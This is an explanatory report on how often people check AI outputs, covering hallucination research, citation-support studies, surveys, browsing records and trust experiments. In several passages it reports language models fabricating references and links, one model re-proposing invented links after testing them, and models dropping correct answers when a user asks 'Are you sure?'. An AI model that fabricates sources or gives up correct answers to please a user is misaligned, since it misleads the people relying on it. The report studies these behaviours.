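# Do people check AI outputs when they have the means to?

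## What does it mean to check an AI's output?

Checking, or verifying, an AI output means comparing it with something independent of it, such as a source document, a test result or raw data. Most of the outputs this report covers come from large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and then write answers, summaries, references and computer code. Companies sell these models as chatbots, search tools and agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Most of these products give users some means of checking, such as a link beside a claim or a request for approval before an agent deletes a file. Researchers in psychology, computer science, law and medicine have tried to measure how often people use these means.

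### Why language models produce false statements

A hallucination is something an AI system states as fact that is false or has no source. One kind is the fabricated citation, a reference to a case, study, quotation or document that does not exist. A US federal court sanctioned lawyers over invented precedents in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023).

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, traced models' false statements to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns the statistical patterns of a large body of text. Models rarely misspell because spelling follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday can't be worked out from a pattern, so a model has little basis for choosing the right date over the other 364 if it appeared once or never in the training text. Kalai and colleagues proved that a model's rate of false statements is roughly at least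 twice the rate at which the same model, used as a classifier, would confuse valid statements with invalid ones. This implies a minimum error rate for facts without a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

The second stage, post-training, could teach a model to admit ignorance. Most of the tests developers use to compare models discourage this, because they give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores a tenth of a point on average, which is more than the model would get for admitting ignorance. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. *The System Hallucination Scale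 (SHS)* (2026) lists two further explanations: a mathematical proof that no language model can be right on every possible input, and training on the judgments of human raters, who tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

A published hallucination rate can differ from the share of a model's answers that are wrong. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported that rate for an unreleased Google model on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions. The blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026) explains that the benchmark's rate is calculated only from the questions a model failed to get right, as the share where it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it did not know. By that definition, a model that answers half the questions correctly and has a rate of 4.2% gives a wrong answer to about 2% of all the questions.

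### Why a link does not show that the source supports the answer

Many AI products search the web and attach links to what they write, but some of the links are dead. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from ten models and research agents made by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. To see whether each dead link had ever worked, they looked it up in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, and classed it as invented if the archive had no copy. Between 3% and 13% of all links were classed as invented, depending on the system. The archive is incomplete, so a few of those may have been real pages that it never saved.

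A link that opens is weak evidence too. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 130 research questions to 14 models and tested whether each cited link opened, whether the page was on the same topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links opened and at least 80% led to a page on the topic, but the share of claims with support ranged from 39% to 77%. All of GPT-5.4's links worked, but its support rate was 48%. When its allowance rose from 2 tool calls, including searches, to 150, its support rate fell from 79% to 17%, while its links worked as well as before. A language model judged the citations, after the researchers had calibrated it on 50 to 100 of its own verdicts. It marked a claim as unsupported whenever the page was unclear or didn't address the claim, so some of the unsupported claims may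 well be true.

A cited page may support a claim even if the model didn't use it to produce that claim. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes models that answer from what they learned in training and then attach a document that happens to fit, which accounted for up to 57% of citations in its experiment. Readers can still use such a document to check whether the claim is true. However, *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that four popular AI search engines cited pages that were themselves machine-written, and checking an AI's answer against such a page is a poor test if both repeat the same mistake.

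### The means of checking

Users now have seven common ways to check an AI's output. One is source links, which appear in chatbots and beneath the AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google places above some search results. Another is the permission prompt, an AI agent's request for a person's approval before the agent acts.

| Means | What it can reveal | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
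| Source link | Whether the page exists and, if the person reads it, whether it supports the claim | Whether the page is right, and what other sources say |
| Quoted passage | The exact words on which a claim rests | The context around them; whether the quotation is genuine, unless the person finds it in the source |
| Tests for code | Whether a program gives the expected result in the cases tried | Faults in other cases; a misunderstanding common to code and test |
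| Preview of changes | Which lines, cells or words the system will alter | Whether the alterations are right, and what they break elsewhere |
| Permission prompt | Which action the agent is about to take | The effects of a command that the person does not understand |
| Confidence mark | Where the system's own estimate of its accuracy is low | Errors that it makes with high confidence |
| Reference checker | Whether a database lists a work with that title, author and year | Whether the work supports the claim |

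Most of these features supply the material for a check and leave the comparing to the person. Someone who clicks "approve" without reading the command has used a permission prompt without checking anything. A confidence mark comes from the system being checked, so it can suggest where to look but can't establish whether the output is correct. The reliability of quoted passages depends largely on how the software produces them. Anthropic's Citations feature ties each reference to exact characters in a source document, but a model that writes out the quotation itself may produce words that don't appear in the source, a failure that Rao and colleagues also observed.

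Reference checkers compare references with database records, but they make many mistakes. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five of them on 104 references, 33 of which had problems such as wrong authors, bad identifiers or no trace of the work. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker flagged fewer sound references, 20, but missed 15 bad ones. For each of the five tools, about half or more of the flagged references were sound. The tools misread PDF files, and their databases have gaps. Someone still has to look up each flagged reference by hand.

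### Acts that resemble a check

Rereading an answer compares it with itself. That may expose a contradiction, but an invented court case reads the same the second time.

A reader who judges that an answer sounds right is comparing it with their own expectations, which language models are very good at meeting. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes fabricated references that pair a respected journal with a title it never published, combine real surnames from the field that never appeared together on such a paper, or nearly paraphrase a genuine title. Each part looks correct on its own. Tone doesn't help either, because models state fabrications in the same fluent and often confident language as facts, as *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out. Answers can also sound sourced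 without giving the reader a source to open. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed answers from a large collection of chats and detected phrases that invoke research, reports or experts in 31.9% of them, and a written web address in 1.33%. Their phrase detector was right only about two times in three, and the saved chats had lost some links, so the true gap is smaller, though still wide.

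Another habit is asking the same system whether it is sure. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions and followed each answer with "Are you sure?" GPT-5.2 went from 133 correct answers to 67. It abandoned 72 correct answers and fixed 6 wrong ones, so a user who took a changed answer as a sign of error would nearly always have been misled. Gemini 3 Pro went from 169 to 174 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 131 to 132, but Claude fell to 49 when the follow-up was "You are wrong!" The models had no search or other tools in this experiment. A system that looks something up when a user doubts it may bring back new evidence, and reading that evidence would be a check.

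Models hold some information about their own errors. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model that was shown wrong answers it had not written replaced 75% of the hardest ones and 99% of those unrelated to the question. However, *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that self-verification helped several models on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, but made one model's confidence signal worse on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. Developers can use such signals to filter out errors before the user sees them. A user who asks the same model for a second opinion still only gets another output to compare with the first.

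Stated confidence has a similar weakness. Saadat and Nemzer also asked each model to rate its certainty from 1 to 100, then added that number to its score if the answer was right and subtracted it if the answer was wrong. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, with 13,795. But a model with the same 169 right answers that gave 100 as its certainty every time would have scored 13,800. Users need a model's confidence to fall when it is wrong, and Gemini's score does not show that it did. GPT-5.2 scored lower, but its score is better evidence of this. It got 8,543 points, compared with the 6,600 it would have got by always giving 100, and it could do so only by reporting less confidence on some of its wrong answers.

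### From a wrong output to a caught error

Between a wrong output and a caught error lie three steps. The person makes a check, the check reveals the error, and the person acts on it, by correcting the output or throwing it away. The chance of getting through all three is a product:

P(caught) = P(check) × P(error seen, given a check) × P(acts, given it is seen)

Suppose an office receives 50 wrong answers from an AI, and its staff check 10% of them, which is 5. They see the error in 60% of those, which is 3, and act on 90% of the errors they see. They therefore catch about 3 errors (2.7 before rounding) and let about 47 through.

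Because the factors multiply, a low one limits what the others can achieve. If a better tool revealed every error in the answers the staff checked, the office would catch 4.5 errors instead of 2.7. If the staff checked every answer with their old tools, they would catch 27. To get people to check more often, designers often add friction, meaning any extra step or delay between an AI output and its acceptance. A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people think before they can accept advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. Review capacity, the amount of output that the available people can examine properly in a given time, limits how much checking can happen.

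The last factor can fail even in software. Rao and colleagues gave a small model, GPT-5 nano, a tool to test its own links. The model ran the tool and then proposed the same links again, and 48 invented links survived up to 14 rounds of correction. A human reviewer may likewise see a fault but lack the time or authority to stop the work.

Research on this chain often uses two rates. The checking rate is either the share of outputs that people check or the share of people who check any. If everyone in a company checks one answer in a hundred, the rate is 1% of outputs but 100% of people, so it matters a great deal which one a study reports. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the person recognises as wrong. In the example it is 3 out of 50, or 6%, although an experiment that told everyone to check might find 60%.

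The formula is a simplification. Its first factor covers only wrong outputs, which people may check more often than right ones if they check whatever looks odd and the errors do look odd. The formula also leaves out errors that an expert recognises from memory without checking, and what is lost when people reject correct answers.

### Trust, reliance and their failures

Much of the vocabulary comes from older research on autopilots, alarms and factory controls. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of using what the machine provides. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. For example, a writer who distrusts a chatbot may still paste in its answer an hour before a deadline.

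Overreliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that it is usually unintentional, and contrast it with underreliance, in which people ignore good advice. Accepting an unchecked answer that turns out to be right is not overreliance. Skipping the check can be sensible when the system is very accurate and the stakes are low.

Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice instead of looking at the evidence oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, quotes the standard definition, which distinguishes two resulting mistakes: following a machine's wrong advice (a commission error) and missing a problem because the machine raised no alarm (an omission error).

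Complacency means checking an automated system less than its known reliability warrants. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that it is more likely with highly reliable systems, which give people little experience with errors. Lee and See describe how the cruise ship Royal Majesty's navigation system malfunctioned and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. In practice, complacency and automation bias are hard to separate, and the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) treats them as overlapping effects of where people direct their attention.

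### What people say, what records show and what experiments measure

Researchers can survey people about whether they check AI outputs. Surveys reach large and varied groups, but respondents forget, may want to appear careful, and may count rereading an output as checking it. Surveys usually measure the share of people who say they check rather than the share of outputs they check.

Browsing histories, clicks and saved chats record what people did without researchers having to ask them, but only what the software stored. Biswas and Lin sorted 489,283 exchanges by whether the user's next message accepted the answer, checked it or challenged it. The chats don't include clicks on sources or searches made elsewhere, so a person who read three outside pages and came back satisfied counts as accepting. A user who typed "Are you sure?" counts as checking, even though that user didn't compare the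 answer with anything independent. Records such as court files and retraction notices cover only the errors that somebody eventually found, and don't show how many outputs people checked in time.

In an experiment, the researchers know which outputs are wrong, often because they planted the errors, so experiments are the most direct source for a detection rate. Researchers can also observe the checking. *Check the box!*, a study of AI-based personnel selection, logged participants' clicks, the pages they opened and the time they spent on the underlying information. But participants may be more careful than they are at work because they know someone is watching, or less careful because they seldom have to live with the consequences of a mistake.

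## How often do people look at the sources behind an AI answer?

Most people who use AI say in surveys that they check its answers at least some of the time, but browsing records show that they rarely open the sources. In one month of data from US adults, about 1% of visits to a Google results page with an AI Overview led to a click on a source that the Overview cited. Part of the difference arises because surveys mostly measure how many people check, while browsing records measure how many answers lead to a click.

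### What people say about checking

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults, matched to the US population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and household income. Seventy percent said AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said it never does. The survey also included an open question about whether, why and how people check AI results. Of the 890 usable replies, 75% reported checking at least sometimes and 24% rarely or never. Only 13% wrote that they "always" check.

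Many of those who check said they didn't trust AI or had already caught it making mistakes, including citing references that didn't exist. Others check when the topic is important, when the result is for work, or when an error would embarrass them. One respondent's employer required it. Another 11% of the replies mentioned checking when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what the person already knows.

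Some people who don't check said they don't because they use AI only for entertainment or small tasks. Others trust it because it has usually been right, or because they believe it has access to the whole internet. A few checked at first but stopped as their trust grew. Others said they use AI to save time, and checking takes time.

The respondents decided for themselves what counted as checking. Some described reading an answer through for grammar and tone, or making sure it addressed their request. Only 25% of the replies described comparing the answer with another source, such as a website, a search engine or an expert. Only these replies clearly described checking in the sense used here, but many of the other respondents didn't say how they check, so the true share is probably higher.

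Smaller surveys of AI users have found similar or higher rates. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, recruited through the researchers' university, LinkedIn and email. Of those who used language models, 38% said they always verify the output, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. But some who said they always verify also said they accept AI-written summaries uncritically. The questionnaire included an example of a hallucination, which alarmed several participants and may have made others more cautious in their answers.

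In *Alignment Debt*, Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria, and 84.6% said they cross-check outputs. Anyone who named an outside source counted as a checker, however rarely they used it. Respondents came from social media and professional networks, and 95% were under 35. Those who complained of wrong answers, misinformation or missing sources were more likely to check than the rest (91.5% vs. 80.8%).

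Ryser and colleagues cite two international surveys that seem to show much less checking. KPMG and the University of Melbourne found that 66% of employees rely on AI output without verifying its accuracy, and the consultancy EY found that fewer than a third of users regularly verify it. These results are compatible with those of Kelley and colleagues, because the same person may check one answer and accept the next ten unchecked.

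### What people say about clicking on links

For its *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, surveyed people in six countries about the AI answers that appear in search results. Just over half had seen one in the previous week. Of those who had, 33% said they always or often click through to the sources, 37% sometimes, and 28% rarely or never. Nearly 40% of those aged 18 to 24 said they click through often, compared with 28% of those aged 55 and over.

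The share of people who click through depends heavily on whether it is measured among everyone or only among people who use chatbots for news. In the Reuters Institute's next survey, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 4% of respondents across 27 markets said they always or often click from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines. Only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news at all. Among people who do, 42% said they always or often click through, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. The Decoder, a technology news site, summarised the 4% figure as almost nobody clicking through.

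People also click on sources for reasons other than checking the answer. When the Reuters Institute asked people why they click from chatbots to news sources, the most common reason was wanting more detail, at 51%. The Decoder reports that 44% click to verify facts and 43% to check the source. Both of these reasons were more common among people who click from chatbots than among those who click from search engines or social media.

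*Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a nationally representative UK study by the polling company Ipsos. AOP, an association of British online publishers, commissioned the study because publishers lose visitors when readers stop at the AI's answer. Among ChatGPT users, 26% said they would click on at least one media link in a response, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode, Google's conversational version of search. These figures show what people said they would do, which is weaker evidence than reports of what they recently did.

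The Ipsos study also suggests that people click less as they get used to the tools. About a quarter of people who used AI Mode once a month finished their search there, compared with almost 40% of daily users. This fits the comments of the Americans who stopped checking as their trust grew, although people who are easily satisfied with AI answers may just use AI Mode more often.

### What browsing records show

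*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), from the US polling organisation Pew Research Center, used browsing records instead of survey questions. The records came from 900 US adults who had agreed to install tracking software. According to TechSpot's *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%*, these people made 68,879 distinct Google searches in March 2025, and 12,593 of those searches (about 18%) produced an AI Overview.

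Chapekis and colleagues found that people clicked on a source cited in an Overview in about 1% of visits to results pages that had one. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an Overview. They were also more likely to end their browsing session after visiting a page with an Overview (26%) than one without (16%).

The 1% figure has several weaknesses:

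- It covers only the first three links in each Overview, which was the most that a desktop page highlighted unless the user asked to see more. Someone who opened the fourth source didn't count as clicking on a citation.
- It covers only the person's next step. Someone who opened another page first and came back to a cited source later would not appear in it.
- The researchers collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, between ten days and six weeks after the searches. If an Overview's links had changed in the meantime, they may have missed some clicks.

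These problems could leave a fair number of clicks uncounted, but the true rate would reach 10% only if nine out of ten clicks were missed.

The comparison between 8% and 15% has a different weakness, because Google doesn't show Overviews at random. In the Pew data, they appeared more often for long searches and searches phrased as questions, and people may click less after such searches even without an Overview. The difference remained after Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the search's length and form and each person's habits, but they could only adjust for what they had measured. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that Google rejected the study, complaining of "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset".

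### What happens when researchers hide the Overviews

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem with a randomised experiment. They recruited 1,065 US Chrome users, who installed an extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks in early 2026. The extension left Google unchanged for one group, while for another it removed any AI Overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the space. More than 95% of these two groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

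The study mainly measured clicks per search on unpaid links to websites outside Google. About 42% of searches triggered an AI Overview. The other searches served as a test of the method, because the extension had no Overview to remove.

| Searches | Clicks per search, Overview shown | Clicks per search, Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| All that triggered an Overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Overview at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
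| Overview lower down the page | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| No Overview triggered | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Overviews therefore reduced clicks by about 38% in the searches where they appeared, and the whole effect came from Overviews at the top of the page. The two groups hardly differed where the extension changed nothing. A June 2026 revision put the reduction at 39.8%. This is close to the drop of nearly half in the Pew records, so the kinds of searches that trigger an Overview are probably not the main reason for the Pew result.

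Many of the extra visits in the group without Overviews were made to find an answer rather than check one, because without an Overview people often have to open a page to get any answer at all. Still, the experiment shows that many people who would have read a source now read only the AI's summary of it. The lost visits don't seem to have been pointless. According to PPC Land, people in the two groups spent similar amounts of time on the pages they opened and were about equally likely to leave them within ten seconds. The drop in clicks was clear for searches that sought information, which made up 71% of the total. It was too small to distinguish from chance for searches aimed at a particular website or a purchase, though there were fewer of these.

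Agarwal and Sen also reported that links inside the Overviews drew about 8% of all clicks. If this means 8% of the clicks in searches with an Overview, people opened a cited source about three times per 100 such searches. That is higher than Pew's 1%, but still low.

Users of AI Mode seem to click even less. Agarwal and Sen sent a third group to AI Mode whenever they searched, and that group made 0.36 outside clicks per search, compared with 0.52 for the group that used Google as usual. The true gap may be wider, because a whole AI Mode conversation counted as one search. However, many people in the AI Mode group dropped out or found ways around the extension, so those who stayed may not be typical. In the Ipsos study, by contrast, people said they would be slightly more likely to click in AI Mode than after an Overview.

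### Do people who trust AI click less?

In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 46% of people who trusted AI search answers said they always or often click through to the sources, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. The institute suggested that people use the links to learn more rather than to test the answer, and that people who click may come to trust the answers because they see that the sources match.

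The experiment by Agarwal and Sen suggests the opposite. Before it began, participants rated their trust in AI-generated information from 1 to 5. When Google displayed an Overview, those who chose 4 or 5 made about 0.10 fewer outside clicks per search than the others. The difference was 0.14 for people who felt comfortable using AI tools. Because the clicks come from records, this is better evidence about behaviour than the survey, but it includes clicks on any outside website, not just on the sources in the Overview.

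Reeves reports that in the Ipsos study, about a third of users felt no need to click when they completely distrusted the source, and about a third felt no need when they completely trusted it. For those who trusted the source, seeing a familiar name beside the answer was enough. It would take controlled experiments to show whether citations generally reassure people in this way.

### What users ask the chatbot itself

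The chatbot conversations that Biswas and Lin analysed include 368,644 user replies to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. In 28.7% of these replies, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or said that the answer was wrong.

This is far above the click rates, but it counts questions and objections put to the same assistant, not checks against an outside source. Some disputes probably follow an outside check. In an example Biswas and Lin made up, an assistant says applications close on Friday, and the user, who has presumably read the notice, replies that it says Monday. But a user can also dispute an answer from memory, or because it seems wrong.

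The 28.7% also covers only answers that received a reply, so it excludes the last answer in every conversation and everyone who left after reading one answer. The rate was 30.3% in the collection of conversations that users chose to share publicly and 25.2% in the other.

The rate of questioning also varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users questioned or disputed more than 70% of the answers. These conversations were more common when users asked for technical help or information than when they asked for writing. Someone who follows the chatbot's advice and finds that their program still doesn't run has an obvious reason to object.

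Only about 1% of the answers in these conversations contained a written web address, so most users had little to click on. Even allowing for links missing from the saved records, asking the chatbot was often the easiest way to find out where a claim came from.

### Why surveys and records disagree

Surveys can find that most people sometimes check the sources behind AI answers even if people check very few of the answers they read. If three-quarters of users checked two of the 200 AI answers they read each month and the rest never checked, 75% of users would report in a survey that they sometimes check, but users would have checked fewer than 1% of all answers.

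This explanation doesn't work as well for people who say "always" or "often". In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 33% of respondents chose one of those words. If they clicked on only one AI answer in four, everyone else never clicked, and everyone saw the same number of answers, people would click through on about 8% of answers, eight times the rate that Chapekis and colleagues recorded. The institute described its results as broadly in line with web-tracking data. Both suggest that most people don't click routinely, but the survey implies much more clicking. The survey covered other countries as well as the US, and Pew missed some clicks. Even so, many respondents probably overstated how often they click.

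The Reuters Institute warns in its 2026 survey that poor recall and the wish to give a respectable answer can distort self-reported figures like these. Some participants told Ryser and colleagues that they verify everything, then described summaries they hadn't verified. They may not have thought of a summary as something to check, so they weren't necessarily trying to look good. None of these studies compared what people said about checking with their own clicks, so we don't know how much people exaggerate.

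Records of clicks on cited sources can also miss some checks. Someone who doubts an Overview can instead read the extracts under the other search results, search again in different words, or ask a colleague. Google was the most common checking tool in Kenya and Nigeria, where 64.5% of the users surveyed by Oyemike and colleagues named it, and American respondents often mentioned search engines too. In the Pew data, people went straight from a page with an Overview to an ordinary result in 8% of visits. Even if all of those visits were checks, adding them to the visits to cited sources would bring the rate to only about 9%.

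How often people check also depends on the task and the stakes. A month of browsing includes many searches for opening hours, spellings and celebrities' ages, which few people would bother to check, while someone answering a survey may be thinking of a work report. A quarter of the participants in the study by Ryser and colleagues said that whether they verify an answer depends on what would happen if it were wrong. The Pew study didn't sort searches by importance, so its overall figure could hide a much higher rate of checking for the important ones.

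Some tasks also require the sources, such as finding academic papers to read. *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026) describes a test with 30 participants on a search engine for academic literature. They clicked on an average of 3.8 results when the page had an AI summary and 4.7 when it didn't, but the difference could easily be due to chance in such a small group.

In a usability study by Kevin Indig and Eric van Buskirk, clicks to outside websites fell by two-thirds on desktop computers and by nearly half on phones when an AI Overview appeared. According to the trade publication MediaCat, the researchers gave 70 US users eight search tasks and recorded their screens, clicks and comments, which produced about 400 encounters with AI Overviews. Clicks fell even though participants had set tasks to complete and may have been more careful than they are at home because they were being recorded.

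A low checking rate does less harm if people choose the right answers to check. Suppose that 10 of 100 answers are wrong and that 5 of those 10 look odd. Someone who checks only those 5 has a checking rate of 5% but examines half of the errors. People who say they check when something seems suspicious are roughly following this strategy. Kelley and colleagues point out that it fails when the errors are hard to spot. An invented reference with a real journal and familiar surnames gives no reason for suspicion, so it would be among the 5 errors that this person never checks.

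## Do citations prompt people to check, or reassure them instead?

Citations do a little of both. In the two experiments that measured trust most directly, people trusted AI answers slightly more when the answers had citations, even though they didn't check most of them. But in another experiment, where the links led to accurate pages, people who saw links accepted fewer wrong answers.

### Why an unused link might reassure

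*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) starts from the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that to trust someone is to stop monitoring them. By this reasoning, a reader who trusts an answer doesn't look up its sources, just as a customer who trusts a mechanic doesn't watch the repair.

Ding and colleagues add that being able to monitor can create trust, even in people who never do it. A garage that lets customers watch the work seems to have nothing to hide, so customers may feel less need to watch. Similarly, a link may suggest that the answer would prove correct if checked, which gives readers a reason not to check it.

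Some readers also take a link as a sign that somebody has already done the checking. In *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), one of the eight Americans interviewed said a link makes it seem that the AI "actually went in and did research". Another said she probably wouldn't check a source if she were in a rush.

If this idea is right, people should trust answers with citations more than answers without them, and people who check should trust an answer less than people who don't.

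### Zero, one or five citations

In March 2024, Ding and colleagues asked 303 people to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and the researchers' software cut them to three sentences. Each answer had zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. The citations were bracketed numbers, and participants had to hover over one to see its web address. The software found the cited pages by searching Google for relevant ones after ChatGPT had written the answer. For 87 of the 197 people who saw citations, it instead showed random links taken from other participants' questions.

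Answers without citations got an average rating of 7.73, compared with 8.10 for those with one citation and 8.17 for those with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. Even the difference between none and one is less certain than the published statistics indicate, because the analysis treated about 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave about ten.

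Participants checked 9.8% of the answers that had citations (193 of 1,976), and 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least one. More people checked when there were five citations (58%) than when there was one (25%), although people are also more likely to touch a citation number by accident when there are five. Checking didn't decline over the ten questions.

In this study, even hovering over a citation number counted as a check. Hovering revealed a web address, which may show that a page is on the wrong topic but can't show that it supports the answer. People therefore probably compared well under 9.8% of answers with a source.

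### Did random citations raise trust?

The comparisons published by Ding and colleagues don't establish their abstract's claim that citations increased trust even when they were random. After adjusting for participants' age, education and other characteristics, they estimated that valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citations, and that trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with valid ones. These estimates put answers with random citations about 0.13 points above answers with none, but they didn't test that difference in the paper. A rough calculation from the group sizes and the spread of the ratings gives a margin of error of about 0.2 points either way, so the true difference could be zero.

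The only direct comparison between random citations and no citations covers answers whose random citations participants had checked. Trust in those answers averaged 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could be due to chance. People therefore did not trust an answer more after seeing the address of an irrelevant source.

A random citation looked exactly like a valid one until people hovered over it to see the address, which most never did. If valid citations reassure people who don't check them, random ones should reassure those people just as much, so the gap of 0.27 points between valid and random citations is hard to explain. Participants checked too few answers for checking to account for much of it, and their trust in later answers didn't fall after they had checked a random citation. Part of the gap probably reflects chance differences between the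 people in the two groups.

### A larger test with bad links

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 US adults and published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. Each participant read answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine searches, on subjects from gun control to vaccine schedules. One group of 785 saw the answers with clickable links, and another of 814 saw the same text without them. Participants rated how accurate, believable, complete, trustworthy and unbiased each answer was, and Li and Aral averaged these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

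Links raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.12 points, also on a seven-point scale. Both effects are small but unlikely to be due to chance. The effect on trust was larger among people without a college degree and people who didn't work in technology. It also varied by subject, and was clear for only three of the nine searches. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) likewise found that source passages raised trust in answers to factual or technical questions, while participants largely ignored them for subjective ones.

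Li and Aral tested whether bad links would lower trust by replacing one link with a broken or irrelevant one in three of the answers that each person in the link group read. Trust fell by 0.02 points, which is within the range of chance. Li and Aral conclude that links create trust even when they are invalid or hallucinated, but the experiment didn't compare answers whose links were all bad with answers that had no links.

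One of the mistakes was Google's own. Its answer about government policies to fight inflation included higher spending and tax cuts, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Links clearly raised trust in this answer, even though readers could have spotted the error from the cited article's title.

Participants did pay some attention to the links. People who had them spent about six seconds longer and made 0.33 more mouse clicks on each answer. If every extra click was on a link, they clicked about one link for every three answers. The extra time was concentrated in the first three answers. Participants spent longest on the first answer they read, but those whose first answer contained a bad link didn't trust it significantly less than the others did.

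The reassurance may fade if people find out whether an answer is right. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 US AI users an example chatbot conversation, with or without source labels or statements of the AI's confidence. These features slightly affected people's first impressions, but the effects disappeared when the researchers revealed whether the answer was correct. In ordinary use, nobody reveals this, so readers who don't check may keep their first impression.

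### Does it matter where the sources appear?

People might check more if sources were easier to see. *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) tested this with 372 people, who each wrote a short essay on a policy question with help from a chatbot that searched the web. Everyone could get the same details about each source, including its title, website and a short extract, but the details appeared in different places.

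| Where the source details appeared | Mouse hovers per person | Sources opened per person | Time spent reading them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind a button ("collapsible") | 24 | 4.5 | 69 seconds |
| In a pop-up over the citation | 23 | 1.2 | 23 seconds |
| In a list below the answer | 36 | 2.2 | 41 seconds |
| In a sidebar next to the text | 41 | 2.6 | 52 seconds |

Hovers far outnumbered clicks in every design. The chatbot gave each person about 26 citations over roughly five exchanges, and people opened less than one source per exchange. They hovered most when the citation details were always visible, but the mouse will also cross a list or sidebar more often by accident because it takes up more of the screen.

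People opened the most sources when the details were hidden. The pop-up probably gave them enough information that opening the page seemed unnecessary. Reading an extract can count as checking if the extract contains the claim. The designs had no significant effect on how much people trusted the chatbot.

These figures are probably higher than they would be in everyday use, because participants had to watch a video about how to access and verify sources and couldn't submit their essay until they had cited at least four. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) describes a similar experiment in which 394 people had to write an essay with no stated minimum number of citations. They clicked on sources an average of only 0.3 to 0.9 times each, depending on the design, and most never clicked at all.

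None of the four designs in that experiment clearly made the chatbot seem more credible than showing no sources did. This doesn't contradict Li and Aral, because the study had about 80 people in each group and could easily have missed an effect as small as theirs.

People may not click many citations even when they are asked to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, without mentioning the references. The students interacted most with ChatGPT's references, where the hover rate was about 22% and the click rate about 12%.

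A sample of 12 students is far too small to estimate how often people in general check, or to show that one system's design works better than another's. One student who clicked at every opportunity would raise the click rate by about eight percentage points. Ouyang and Narechania call the study preliminary, and it shows only that these students left most references unopened.

### Do people trust an answer less because they checked it?

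In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. This fits the idea that trust means not monitoring. People may check because they already doubt an answer, but they may also start to doubt it because of what they find. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to check, so the experiment can't fully separate these explanations.

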